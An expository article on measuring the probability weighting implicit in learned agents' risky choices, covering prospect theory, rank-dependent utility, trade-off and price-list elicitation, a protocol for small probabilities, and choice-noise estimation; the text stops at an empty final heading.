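# Measuring and Constraining the Risk Weighting Implicit in Learned Agents' Choices

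## Risk attitudes and probability weights

Two agents can agree on the probability of every outcome and still choose differently because their risk attitudes differ. One may give up a lot to avoid uncertainty, while the other gives something up to take on more of it. Economists and psychologists have long inferred people's risk attitudes from the bets they accept and refuse. The same methods apply to a learned agent, a system such as a language model or reinforcement-learning policy whose behaviour comes from training. Such an agent may treat a 1% chance as if it were 5%, or ignore it, even though nobody programmed it to.

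### Lotteries and utility

A lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, for example "$100 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing". Its expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability: here $50. The standard theory of rational choice does not require anyone to rank lotteries by expected value. It supposes a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, and it ranks lotteries by expected utility:

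EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where the x's are the outcomes and the p's their probabilities. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. Suppose that u(x) is the square root of x. The lottery above then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the sure amount with a utility of 5 is $25. An agent with this utility function would sell the lottery for anything above $25, although it pays $50 on average. Such an agent is risk averse. A certainty equivalent above the expected value marks a risk-seeking agent, and one equal to it a risk-neutral agent.

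All of the caution in this example comes from utility curvature, meaning that the second $50 adds less utility than the first. Expected utility theory can represent risk attitudes only through this curvature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a simple case in which that seems wrong. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory has to describe both with the same flattening utility function, even though the second person enjoys the second cup as much as the first.

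### Weighting the probabilities

One can instead keep the second drinker's utility function linear and represent the caution in the weights. A probability weighting function, w(p), turns a stated probability p into the weight it gets in the choice; w(p) = p means no distortion. An outcome's decision weight is the number that multiplies its utility when the agent values a lottery. For a lottery with a single prize, the prize's decision weight is w(p).

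Some patterns of choice cannot come from the curvature of the utility function alone. The best known is the Allais paradox, and Collins gives a version with modest sums in online notes on behavioural economics. People tend to prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If u(0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function, however curved, can satisfy both, but an agent that overweights the 1% chance of nothing can make both choices.

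The most widely used weighting function comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When g = 1, the function leaves probabilities unchanged. Moderate values below 1 give an inverse-S curve, steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between, which overweights low probabilities and underweights moderate and high ones. However, *Optimal Investment with Transaction Costs under Cumulative Prospect Theory in Discrete Time* (2015) notes that the function may not be strictly increasing when g is 0.25 or less, so a higher chance of a prize could get a smaller weight. This problem does not arise when g is 0.28 or more.

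Tversky and Kahneman estimated g from the choices of 25 graduate students. A computer showed each student a lottery beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. A second, finer set of amounts then narrowed down the certainty equivalent. The median g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A very large literature builds on this small sample, and *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) still presents the same function and values as the standard ones.

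For an agent with g = 0.61 offered a 1% chance of $1,000, the numerator of w(0.01) is 0.01^0.61, or 0.0603. The denominator is (0.01^0.61 + 0.99^0.61)^(1/0.61), which is 1.0541^(1/0.61), or 1.0903. So w(0.01) = 0.0603 / 1.0903, or about 0.055. If utility is linear, the lottery is worth about $55 to this agent, compared with an expected value of $10.

Utility is rarely quite linear, which makes the two sources of risk attitude hard to separate. Tversky and Kahneman's median utility function for gains was x^0.88, a slight curve. With that curve and no probability weighting, the certainty equivalent of the same lottery is about $5. With both, it is about $37. An observer who saw only the $37 and assumed linear utility would infer a weight of 0.037, which is a third too low. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) makes the general point that fitting a certainty equivalent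 directly does not isolate w(p), because it reflects both functions.

Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which is another reason not to rely on the third decimal of 0.055, the formula's weight for a 1% chance. They warned that the function is not well behaved below that range, where people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. Their median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 (5% of the prize) and a 1% chance of $400 at $12 (3%), so the formula gets the order of magnitude right.

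### Dominance

Most comparisons between lotteries depend on the agent's tastes, but a few depend on them little or not at all. Option A first-order dominates option B if A's chance of reaching each outcome level is at least as high as B's, and higher for some level. For example, a 2% chance of $1,000 first-order dominates a lottery with a 1% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $990. Anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer the first lottery. Dominance depends only on the chances, not on which event brings the money. On a fair coin, a bet that pays $110 on tails dominates a bet that pays $100 on heads, even though the second bet pays more if the coin lands heads.

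Second-order dominance adds an aversion to risk. A second-order dominates B if every expected-utility maximiser with increasing, concave utility finds A at least as good as B, and some find it better. For example, a sure $50 second-order dominates an even chance of $100 or nothing. The two have the same average, but the gamble's outcomes are more spread out, so no such agent prefers it. Neither option first-order dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely to pay at least $100 and the sure sum is more likely to pay at least $50.

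### Rank-dependent utility

An agent can choose a dominated lottery if w is applied separately to each outcome's probability, which is the obvious way to extend w to lotteries with several prizes. Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, grants that this method looks natural at first but argues that it is questionable. In the example of first-order dominance just given, with g = 0.61 and linear utility, w(0.02) is 0.081, so the 2% chance of $1,000 is worth $81. Each of the two prizes in the inferior lottery gets a weight of 0.055, so that lottery is worth $110. The agent takes the worse option merely because its chance of winning is split between two prizes. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) identifies the same defect in the original prospect theory of 1979, whose defenders could avoid it by supposing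 that people discard transparently dominated options while editing the problem.

The economist John Quiggin found a better repair in 1982. Rank-dependent utility ranks the outcomes and applies w to the probability of getting at least each outcome. The decision weight of an outcome is then a difference:

weight of x = w(probability of x or better) − w(probability of better than x)

Consider a lottery that pays $1,000 with probability 0.01, $100 with probability 0.98 and nothing with probability 0.01. With g = 0.61 the weights are:

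- for $1,000, w(0.01) = 0.0553;
- for $100, w(0.99) − w(0.01) = 0.9116 − 0.0553 = 0.8563;
- for nothing, 1 − w(0.99) = 0.0884.

The weights add up to 1, and with linear utility the lottery is worth about $141, compared with an expected value of $108. The two 1% outcomes get different weights because one is the best outcome and the other is the worst. A 1% outcome in the middle of the ranking, with a 50% chance of a better outcome, would get a weight of only about 0.005. This rule therefore overweights unlikely outcomes at either extreme, while an unlikely outcome in the middle may well get less weight than its probability.

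Rank dependence also restores first-order dominance. The lottery with two pieces is now valued at $80.84, just under the $81.10 of the better lottery. But rank dependence does not restore second-order dominance. A sure $10 second-order dominates a 1% chance of $1,000, yet the agent in the worked example values that chance at $55 and will turn down even a sure $50 to get it. An agent can therefore pass every test of first-order dominance while severely distorting small probabilities.

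Tversky and Kahneman built the rank-dependent rule into their 1992 theory, cumulative prospect theory, and applied it twice. The theory measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. For a gain, the decision weight is the difference given above, with a function w⁺. For a loss, the ranking runs from the other end, with a second function w⁻:

weight of a loss x = w⁻(probability of x or worse) − w⁻(probability of worse than x)

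The value of the lottery is the sum of the weighted utilities of its gains and losses. "Advances in Prospect Theory" gives the example of a die that pays its number in dollars if the number is even and costs its number in dollars if it is odd. The $6 gain gets w⁺(1/6), the $4 gain gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and the $2 gain gets w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). Losses are weighted starting with the largest, so the $5 loss gets w⁻(1/6). At the paper's median parameters, the three gains have weights of 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, though each has a probability of one in six. The weights of a mixed lottery need not add up to 1, because gains and losses have separate weighting functions. Here they add up to about 0.87.

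The theory also makes the utility function steeper for losses, which is called loss aversion. The median estimate multiplied the utility of a loss by 2.25, enough to make an agent refuse bets that mix gains and losses on nearly equal terms. When the outcomes are all gains or all losses, the curvature of the utility function and the probability weighting together produce a fourfold pattern, in which people seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern.

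### What "implicit" means

None of this requires the agent to contain a weighting function. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether utility is a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire, or only a convenient way to represent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these views psychological realism and formalism. Formalism is enough for the risk weighting of a learned agent. A weighting w is implicit in the agent's choices if they are approximately the choices that w would produce. The weights summarise those choices equally well whether or not some part of the trained network computes something like w(p).

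*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studies the risky choices of language models by combining a value function, a weighting function and a noisy choice rule, then adjusting four parameters until the predicted choices come close to the observed ones. One version of this choice model has separate noise parameters for gains and losses. The other has a single parameter for how decisively the language model chooses, plus a loss-aversion coefficient. Both versions are descriptions of choices, so the loss-aversion coefficient, which appears in only one of them, is hardly something the researchers found inside the network.

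A weighting function w estimated from one kind of choice may not describe an agent's choices of other kinds. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that decision weights shift with the wording of a lottery and with the number, spacing and level of its outcomes. If rewording the question changes an agent's weights a great deal, a single w describes that agent badly.

### Why small probabilities matter most

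The same function does very different damage at different points of the scale. These are the weights for a single gain with g = 0.61:

| Probability | Weight | Weight minus probability | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | +4.5 points | 5.5 |
| 5% | 0.132 | +8.2 points | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.186 | +8.6 points | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.421 | −7.9 points | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.712 | −18.8 points | 0.79 |

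The value of a lottery is the value of its prize multiplied by a probability weight, so the effect of a distortion depends on the ratio of the weight to the probability. Underweighting a 50% chance by eight percentage points reduces the lottery's value by about a sixth. Overweighting a 1% chance by four and a half points, the smallest distortion in the table when measured in points, makes the lottery worth more than five times as much, while underweighting it by one point gives the prize no weight at all.

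For the same reason, the choice of formula matters much more at the end of the scale than in the middle, where it makes little difference. Collins plots Drazen Prelec's alternative function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a = 0.6. At 50% it gives 0.448, close to the 1992 function's 0.421. At 1% it gives 0.082, nearly 50% more than the 1992 function's 0.055.

People, at least, seem to overweight small probabilities with real money as well as play money. Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. They also report an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, these students priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value on average.

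Rare accidents with very large losses lie at this end of the scale too. With linear utility and no distortion, an agent would pay up to $10,000 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 million. With the 1992 function for losses, w⁻(0.01) is about 0.040, so the agent would pay up to about $40,000. An agent that rounds 1% down to zero would pay nothing, and a test that used only even chances would not reveal this.

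## Designing choices that reveal the weight given to small probabilities

An agent with linear utility and a probability weighting parameter of g = 0.61 will report a certainty equivalent of about $55 for a 1% chance of $1,000. An agent that does not distort probabilities will report the same amount if its utility function is x^1.59, since 0.01 × 1,000^1.59 ≈ 55^1.59. The first agent overweights the chance of winning, while the second weights it accurately but gets more utility from each additional dollar than from the one before.

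More questions of the same kind do not settle the matter. If utility is a power function x^a, the certainty equivalent c of a chance p of a prize X satisfies

c / X = w(p)^(1/a)

Whatever value of a the researcher assumes, the function w(p) = (c/X)^a fits every answer exactly. Lotteries with one prize and otherwise nothing therefore cannot separate utility curvature from probability weighting, however many of them the agent answers. A researcher who assumes the 1992 weighting function will get a single pair of estimates, but only because the formula rules out the other pairs. The formula is also least helpful at the small probabilities that matter most. When p is small, the 1992 function is close to p^g, which is just what a power utility function produces without any distortion. For a prize of $1,000,000 the two agents have these certainty equivalents:

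| Chance of $1,000,000 | Expected value | Linear utility, g = 0.61 | Utility x^1.59, no distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $100 | $3,600 | $3,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $14,500 | $12,900 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $55,300 | $55,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $186,000 | $235,000 |

With a little noise in the answers, these two agents would be indistinguishable when the chance of winning is below 10%. But the first values a coin flip for the same prize at $421,000, and the second values it at $646,000.

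### Equal steps of utility

The solution is to measure the utility function first, using questions that can be interpreted without knowing w. Wakker and Deneffe proposed the trade-off method for this purpose in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. The method compares two lotteries instead of a lottery and a sure amount.

Take a fair coin and two reference outcomes, R = $3,600 and r = $2,500. Option A pays $3,600 on heads and nothing on tails. Option B pays $2,500 on heads and some amount on tails, which the experimenter varies until the agent finds the options equally good. Call that amount x₁, and let x₀ be the zero that option A pays on tails. In the next question option A pays x₁ on tails, and the experimenter looks for the amount x₂ that makes option B equally good. Under rank-dependent utility the two answers imply

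[1 − w(½)] × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = w(½) × [u(R) − u(r)]

[1 − w(½)] × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = w(½) × [u(R) − u(r)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal too. Dividing both by 1 − w(½) cancels the weight and leaves u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀), so x₂ is as far above x₁ in utility as x₁ is above x₀. Further questions extend the sequence. The method requires only that the agent treat the coin the same way each time and that every x stay below r, so that the ranking of the outcomes never changes.

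An agent with square-root utility and no probability distortion would answer $100, $400, $900 and $1,600. If the same agent weighted probabilities with g = 0.61, it would answer $53, $211, $474 and $843. The distortion changes all four amounts but not their ratio, 1 : 4 : 9 : 16, so either sequence reveals the square-root utility.

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method without stating any probabilities. In one experiment, participants chose between two operations, and their remaining years of life depended on which of two diseases they had. In the other, the return on an investment depended on who won an election. Afterwards, participants stated what chance of the top outcome, x₄, would be as good as x₁ for certain. An expected-utility maximiser would say 25%. The average answer was 36% for money and 54% for years of life, although utility had shown similar curvature for both in the trade-off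 questions. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution about years of life came from departures from expected utility, not from the utility function. But the questions are demanding, and the researchers excluded nine of the 54 participants in the life-duration experiment for missing or inconsistent answers.

### From utilities to weights

Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, added a second step that turns the utilities into weights. Suppose that the sequence has k steps, and set u(x₀) = 0 and u(xₖ) = 1, so that u(xⱼ) = j/k. The experimenter now varies a probability p′ until the agent is indifferent between xⱼ for certain and a chance p′ of xₖ, otherwise x₀. The lottery is worth w(p′) and the sure amount is worth j/k, so

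w(p′) = j/k

No step uses a formula for w or u. The square-root agent with g = 0.61 is indifferent between $53 for certain and an 18% chance of $843, so w(0.18) is about 0.25.

This second step asks for a probability, whereas the first asks for an amount of money. People tend to give more importance to whichever dimension they answer in, and Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, avoided the switch by holding p′ fixed and varying an outcome z. For low probabilities they compared a chance p′ of xᵢ, otherwise xⱼ, with a chance p′ of the better outcome xₖ, otherwise z. Indifference implies

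w(p′) / [1 − w(p′)] = [u(xⱼ) − u(z)] / [u(xₖ) − u(xᵢ)]

The drawback of this version is that z usually falls between two members of the sequence, so the researcher has to estimate its utility. In their experiment with economics students, the median weight of a 10% chance was 0.253 when they joined the points with straight lines and 0.224 when they fitted a power curve. That difference is tolerable at 10%, the lowest probability they tested, but the estimate matters far more at lower probabilities.

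### Why the bottom of the grid must be fine

A sequence of k equal steps in utility cannot reveal a weight smaller than 1/k. Blavatskyy (2006) notes in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* that experiments with the trade-off method used six steps at most. The smallest weight that six steps can identify is 1/6, which an agent with g = 0.61 already gives to a probability of 8%. Measuring a weight of 0.001 requires an outcome with a thousandth of the top prize's utility, and reaching that outcome takes a sequence of a thousand equal steps.

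A straight line from zero to x₁ is not a reliable estimate of the utilities in between. For the square-root agent, an outcome one hundredth the size of x₁ has a tenth of its utility. On a six-step scale, x₁ has utility 1/6, so the smaller outcome has utility 1/60, but the straight line gives 1/600. Every weight inferred from that outcome would be ten times too small.

The grid needs to be fine only near the bottom, which repeated halving reaches quickly. Two trade-off questions give x₁ and x₂, with u(x₂) twice u(x₁). The experimenter then finds the probability p* at which the agent is indifferent between x₁ for certain and that chance of x₂, otherwise nothing. Because u(x₂) is twice u(x₁), w(p*) = ½. For an agent with g = 0.61, p* is about 65%. The sure amount that the agent values as much as a p* chance of the top prize has half the prize's utility. Using each new amount as the next prize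 halves the utility again, so ten questions reach 1/1,024 of the top prize's utility.

In any chain, mistakes in earlier answers carry over to later ones. If the true weight of p* is 0.52 instead of 0.50, the tenth amount has a utility of 0.0014, nearly 50% more than the 0.0010 that the researcher assumes. Blavatskyy compared procedures on the assumption that random errors are independent and add to the value of each lottery. He found that when trade-off questions are at least as error-prone as the others, asking a few of them and then halving gives the smallest expected sum of squared errors for long grids. A long grid here has roughly 19 or more outcomes if the trade-off questions use a probability with a weight of up to one half. Under his criterion, however, an error of 0.001 counts equally at the top and bottom of the scale, although at the bottom it can be as large as the weight itself.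 Anyone interested in small probabilities should therefore check the halving directly. A longer trade-off sequence makes this possible, because halving x₄ twice should lead back to x₁.

His formulas also give a reason to build the sequence with a coin flip. The variance of the utilities is inversely proportional to the square of the decision weight on the sequence's outcomes, so tying those outcomes to a 1% event would magnify every error.

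### Price lists and what they cover

Most experiments use a simpler design called a price list, a table of choices in which one option gradually improves from row to row. The row where the agent switches brackets its point of indifference. The best-known list, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, has ten rows. In the first, option A pays $2.00 with probability 1/10 and $1.60 with probability 9/10, while option B pays $3.85 with probability 1/10 and $0.10 with probability 9/10. The probability of the higher payoff rises by 1/10 with each row, reaching certainty in the last. An agent that ranks lotteries by expected value chooses A in the first four rows and then switches to B.

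An agent with linear utility and g = 0.61 chooses A five times, and so does an agent with utility x^0.7 and no distortion. Both would appear slightly risk averse on the list. But the first agent values a 1% chance of $1,000 at $55, and the second values it at $1.39.

Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010), in *Risk and Time Preferences*, designed three lists that together separate curvature from weighting, and used them with 181 villagers in Vietnam. These are some of the 35 rows, with amounts in thousands of dong:

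| Series and row | Option A | Option B | Expected value, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, row 1 | 30% of 40, 70% of 10 | 10% of 68, 90% of 5 | 7.7 |
| 1, row 7 | 30% of 40, 70% of 10 | 10% of 150, 90% of 5 | −0.5 |
| 1, row 14 | 30% of 40, 70% of 10 | 10% of 1,700, 90% of 5 | −155.5 |
| 2, row 1 | 90% of 40, 10% of 30 | 70% of 54, 30% of 5 | −0.3 |
| 2, row 14 | 90% of 40, 10% of 30 | 70% of 130, 30% of 5 | −53.5 |
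| 3, row 1 | 50% of 25, 50% of −4 | 50% of 30, 50% of −21 | 6.0 |
| 3, row 7 | 50% of 1, 50% of −8 | 50% of 30, 50% of −11 | −13.0 |

The first series alone can't separate the curvature of utility from the weighting of probabilities. The researchers assumed power utility and Prelec's weighting function, which give each person an exponent for utility and a parameter a for weighting. A person who switches at row 7 of the first series could have no curvature and no distortion (1 and 1), a good deal of both (0.4 and 0.4), or any of five pairs in between. Depending on the pair, the weight of a 1% chance is anything from 0.01 to 0.16. Switching at row 7 of the second series also fits five pairs, from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 1. Overweighting small probabilities makes B more attractive in the first series, while underweighting large ones makes it less attractive in the second, so the two sets of pairs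 overlap only at 0.7 and 0.7.

The design is elegant, but its lowest probability is 10%. The average villager had a weighting parameter of about 0.74, which in Prelec's formula implies a weight of 0.045 for a 1% chance. That weight is an extrapolation, because no villager saw a 1% chance. The evidence on losses is even more limited, because they appear only in the third series, where every probability is 50%.

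Some adaptations use only 50% chances. Science of Behavior Change's *Risk Preferences Task* (2017) has 27 choices between two jars, each with two balls that are equally likely to be drawn. In the series for gains, one jar pays 400 or 300 Kenyan shillings and the other pays 50 or an amount that rises from 620 to 1,300. The only decision weights in such choices are w(½) and 1 − w(½), so the answers are compatible with any shape of w near zero. For example, the 1992 function with g = 0.61 and Prelec's function with a = 0.39 both give a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, but they give a 1% chance weights of 0.055 and 0.16. Even bets can help find the shape of the utility function, as in the trade-off method, but measuring the weight given to small probabilities requires choices that include them.

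### Putting the questions to a learned agent

Researchers developed these instruments for people, who tire after a few dozen questions. A language model can answer many more, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier questions don't affect the answer. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the three series to seven language models, asking each question repeatedly and counting the choices. Testing language models also raises problems that don't arise with people.

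A model may have seen well-known test questions during training. The Holt and Laury rows and the Allais paradox appear in many papers and textbooks, usually with the typical human answer nearby, and a model that reproduces that answer reveals little about how it would treat a new lottery. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) uses both a much-cited 1999 questionnaire, with an item that offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, and a set of lottery pairs with randomly generated amounts and probabilities. Random lotteries are much safer test material, but it is still worth asking a few published questions alongside near-copies with unfamiliar numbers, because a large gap between the two sets of answers would suggest recall.

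A model may also answer by calculating expected values. Wang, Lin and colleagues asked two reasoning models to think step by step but forbade this calculation, which keeps the answers from reducing to multiplication. But if the deployed agent will be free to calculate, the restricted test measures a different agent. It is sensible to ask the questions both with and without the restriction, and to treat the unrestricted version as the measurement of interest.

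The order of the options, their labels and the wording can all sway the answer. Swapping the options and averaging the results removes a constant preference for the first position. Wang, Li and Chen wrote five phrasings of each type of prompt to average out the effect of wording. This is good practice, but the spread across phrasings should be reported too. Layout also affects people. *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect* finds that gamblers stop overvaluing the riskiest bets when they consider each bet in isolation. It suggests this is because payoffs are usually easier to compare than probabilities, so a huge prize stands out beside small ones. A price list may well create this contrast by showing a whole column of payoffs at once, so each row should be a separate question.

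Some models decline to gamble or reply that they have no preferences. Dropping those replies is harmless only if refusals are equally common across all the choices, and they could easily be more frequent for long shots or large losses. Presenting the choice as a decision on behalf of a client or an employer should reduce refusals. The researcher can then calculate the weight twice, counting every remaining refusal first as a choice of the sure amount and then as a choice of the lottery. If the two results are far apart, the model's weight at that probability is unknown.

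Disbelief is harder to detect. A free one-in-10,000 chance of $1,000,000 resembles a fraud, and a model that doubts the offer may act as if the chance were smaller than stated, which will look like underweighting. The trade-off questions avoid this problem because they need only an event that the agent treats consistently, which is why they worked with unnamed diseases and elections, but the later questions about small probabilities do not. It helps to describe a mechanism, such as a draw from 10,000 numbered balls, and to vary the prize. Under rank-dependent utility, a one-in-10,000 chance has the same weight for $100,000 as for $1,000,000, so a weight that falls as the prize grows suggests that the agent doubts the larger prize.

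Testing small probabilities still requires large prizes. A 0.0001 chance of $1,000 is worth ten cents on average, and few agents will distinguish carefully among smaller sums. Chark, Chew and Zhong (2020), in *Individual Preference for Longshots*, offered people real lotteries at such odds by using Chinese state lottery tickets, with winning chances from 0.00001 to 0.1 and prizes from 10 to 10,000,000 yuan. Nobody can pay a language model in this way, and hypothetical money may be a poor guide. Holt and Laury, summarizing their earlier experiment in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, report that people became much more risk averse as real payoffs grew, whereas scaling up imaginary payoffs had no significant effect. Laury and Holt found a similar gap for losses. More than half of the people who were risk averse for hypothetical gains sought risk for hypothetical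 losses, but with cash the most common pattern was risk aversion for both. Researchers therefore need a separate test to learn whether a weight measured from a model's answers about imaginary millions carries over to a model that controls a real budget.

*High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* proposes binary-lottery rewards as an alternative to large payments for human participants. Instead of money, participants earn chances of winning one fixed prize, and the experimenter sets the conversion rate so that an expected-utility maximiser will behave as if it had a particular utility function. This works only if the participant treats probabilities linearly, so it cannot be used to test whether an agent does.

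### A protocol for probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.1

The following procedure combines trade-off questions, halving and sure amounts. It is for agents that can read stated odds. A reinforcement-learning policy that has to learn the odds from experience needs different tests, because it would take 10,000 draws on average to encounter a one-in-10,000 event once.

1. **Set the scene.** The agent chooses on behalf of an organisation, and all amounts are changes from the organisation's present position. Every question offers two options in a fresh conversation. Each appears in both orders and in five phrasings, which also vary how the probability is written ("1 in 10,000", "0.01%").

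2. **Find each point of indifference from choices.** Asking the agent to name its certainty equivalent invites a calculation. Offer about twelve values of the varying amount in random order instead, and take the value at which the agent chooses each option half the time. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen made their participants switch only once in each list. Do not impose this on a learned agent, since repeated switching is evidence of choice noise.

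3. **Build four equal steps of utility.** Use a fair coin with r = $1,000,000 and R = $1,200,000, start from x₀ = 0, and find x₁ to x₄. If x₄ comes out above r, reduce the gap between R and r and begin again.

4. **Find the probability with a weight of one half.** This is the p* at which a chance of x₂, otherwise nothing, is as good as x₁ for certain. Then halve x₄ twice. If the result is not close to x₁, the agent's answers do not fit a single utility function and weighting function, and the remaining steps will not produce meaningful weights.

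5. **Halve $1,000,000 fourteen times.** The last amount has 1/16,384 of the utility of the prize, or about 0.00006, which is low enough to register an undistorted weight of 0.0001. With linear utility this amount is $61. With square-root utility it is less than a cent, and the prize has to be much larger. An error in p* grows along the chain: if its weight is really 0.52, the last utility is 73% higher than assumed.

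6. **Measure the weights.** For the probabilities 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, find the sure amount that is as good as that chance of $1,000,000. Its position among the halved amounts gives the weight to within a factor of two without any assumed formula, and a power curve between the two neighbouring amounts narrows it further. At 0.0001, an agent with linear utility and no distortion is indifferent at $100, between the thirteenth amount ($122) and the fourteenth ($61). With g = 0.61 it is indifferent at $3,600, between the eighth ($3,906) and the ninth ($1,953). An agent that turns down the lottery even for the fourteenth amount has a weight below 0.00006, and the data cannot distinguish this from zero.

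7. **Repeat everything for losses.** The options become a certain cost and a small chance of losing $1,000,000, and the reference outcomes in step 3 become losses of $1,000,000 and $1,200,000. Do not reuse the utilities or the p* from the gains, because cumulative prospect theory allows both functions to differ. Do not give the agent a starting balance to cover the losses either, or it may treat them as smaller gains.

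8. **Add checks.** Offer a 2-in-10,000 chance of the prize against a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same prize. An agent that often picks the dominated option is not reading the small probabilities, and its weights mean nothing. Repeat step 6 with a prize of $100,000, dividing each utility by that of the new prize, to look for disbelief. Record refusals separately for each probability.

Each domain needs 28 points of indifference: four for the equal steps, one for p*, two for the check on it, fourteen for the halving and seven for the weights. Testing each point with twelve values, two orders and five phrasings takes 3,360 questions for gains and as many for losses, not counting repetitions or the checks in step 8. That is too many for a human participant but a modest number for a language model. However, the questions must run in sequence because each halving starts from the answer to the one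 before.

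## Estimating weights from noisy answers and model logits

Few agents will switch cleanly from the lottery to the sure amount at a single row in such a protocol. A language model may take the lottery in seven conversations out of ten and the sure amount in the other three. Estimating a weight from these answers requires an assumption about the choice noise, and a poor assumption can shift the estimate as much as a real distortion of probability would.

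### The choice rule and the likelihood

Economists usually describe noisy choices with a random-utility model. The agent values each option, adds a random error to each value and takes the option with the higher total. If the values are V_A and V_B, and the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(V_A/s) / [exp(V_A/s) + exp(V_B/s)]

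This is the softmax or logit rule, and s is the amount of noise. The agent chooses each of two equally good options half the time. It chooses A 73% of the time if A is better by s, and 95% of the time if A is better by 3s. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, has Gaussian errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives both models from the same starting point.

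For any candidate values of the parameters (say g, a utility exponent and s), the rule gives a probability to every answer. If the agent chose A n_A times and B n_B times in a question, that question adds

n_A ln P(A) + n_B ln P(B)

to the log-likelihood, and the maximum-likelihood estimates are the parameters that make the total as large as possible. Wang, Lin and colleagues fitted curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting to language models in this way. For their confidence intervals they simulated new answers from the fitted choice model and estimated the parameters again. Such intervals show how much the estimates would vary by chance if the choice model were right. They can be narrow even if it is wrong.

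The answers do not determine the units of utility. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that multiplying all the values and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. This does not affect estimates of w(p), because w(p) is a ratio of two utilities.

Some of the noise in a language model's answers arises because the software draws each piece of text at random from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely piece. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) argues that a random-utility model still applies at zero, because the error then stands for unexplained differences between the 240 dilemmas in its survey. Repeating a question averages out the random draws but not these unexplained differences.

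### Errors that look like overweighting

Suppose an agent chooses between a 1% chance of $1,000 and each of 20 sure amounts, from $50 to $1,000 in steps of $50. It maximises expected value but errs in 5% of choices, whatever the sure amount. The lottery is worth $10, so every choice of the lottery is a mistake, and the agent makes 20 × 0.05 = 1 such mistake on average. A researcher who multiplies the number of lottery choices by the $50 step will report an average certainty equivalent of $50 and a weight of 0.05. The agent does not distort probabilities, yet this weight is close to the 0.055 given by the 1992 function with g = 0.61.

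When the probability is high, mistakes bias the estimate downward instead. If the chance of $1,000 is 99%, the lottery is better in 19 rows. Mistakes reduce the average number of lottery choices from 19 to 18.1, and the certainty equivalent from $950 to $905. Errors alone can therefore make an agent appear to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, as in an inverse-S curve.

Fitting the softmax rule doesn't solve the problem. Under that rule, mistakes become rarer as they become more expensive, but over many repetitions this agent takes the lottery 5% of the time in every row, even against $1,000. If weights cannot be negative, the best fit is w(0.01) = 0 with s at about $180, which predicts that the agent will take the lottery 43% of the time against $50 and 0.4% against $1,000. This fit implies that the agent ignores the 1% chance completely, whereas the earlier estimate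 from the same answers was that it overweighted that chance fivefold.

A better choice model adds a fixed error rate e:

P(A) = e + (1 − 2e) × (softmax probability of A)

With e = 0.05 and very little other noise, this fits the answers perfectly for every certainty equivalent below $50, so the answers show only that the weight is less than 0.05. Learning more requires a different grid. If the 20 sure amounts run from $0.50 to $19.50 in $1 steps, the lottery is better in ten rows and worse in ten. On average, the mistakes then cancel and even the crude count gives $10.

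### Risk aversion that looks like noise

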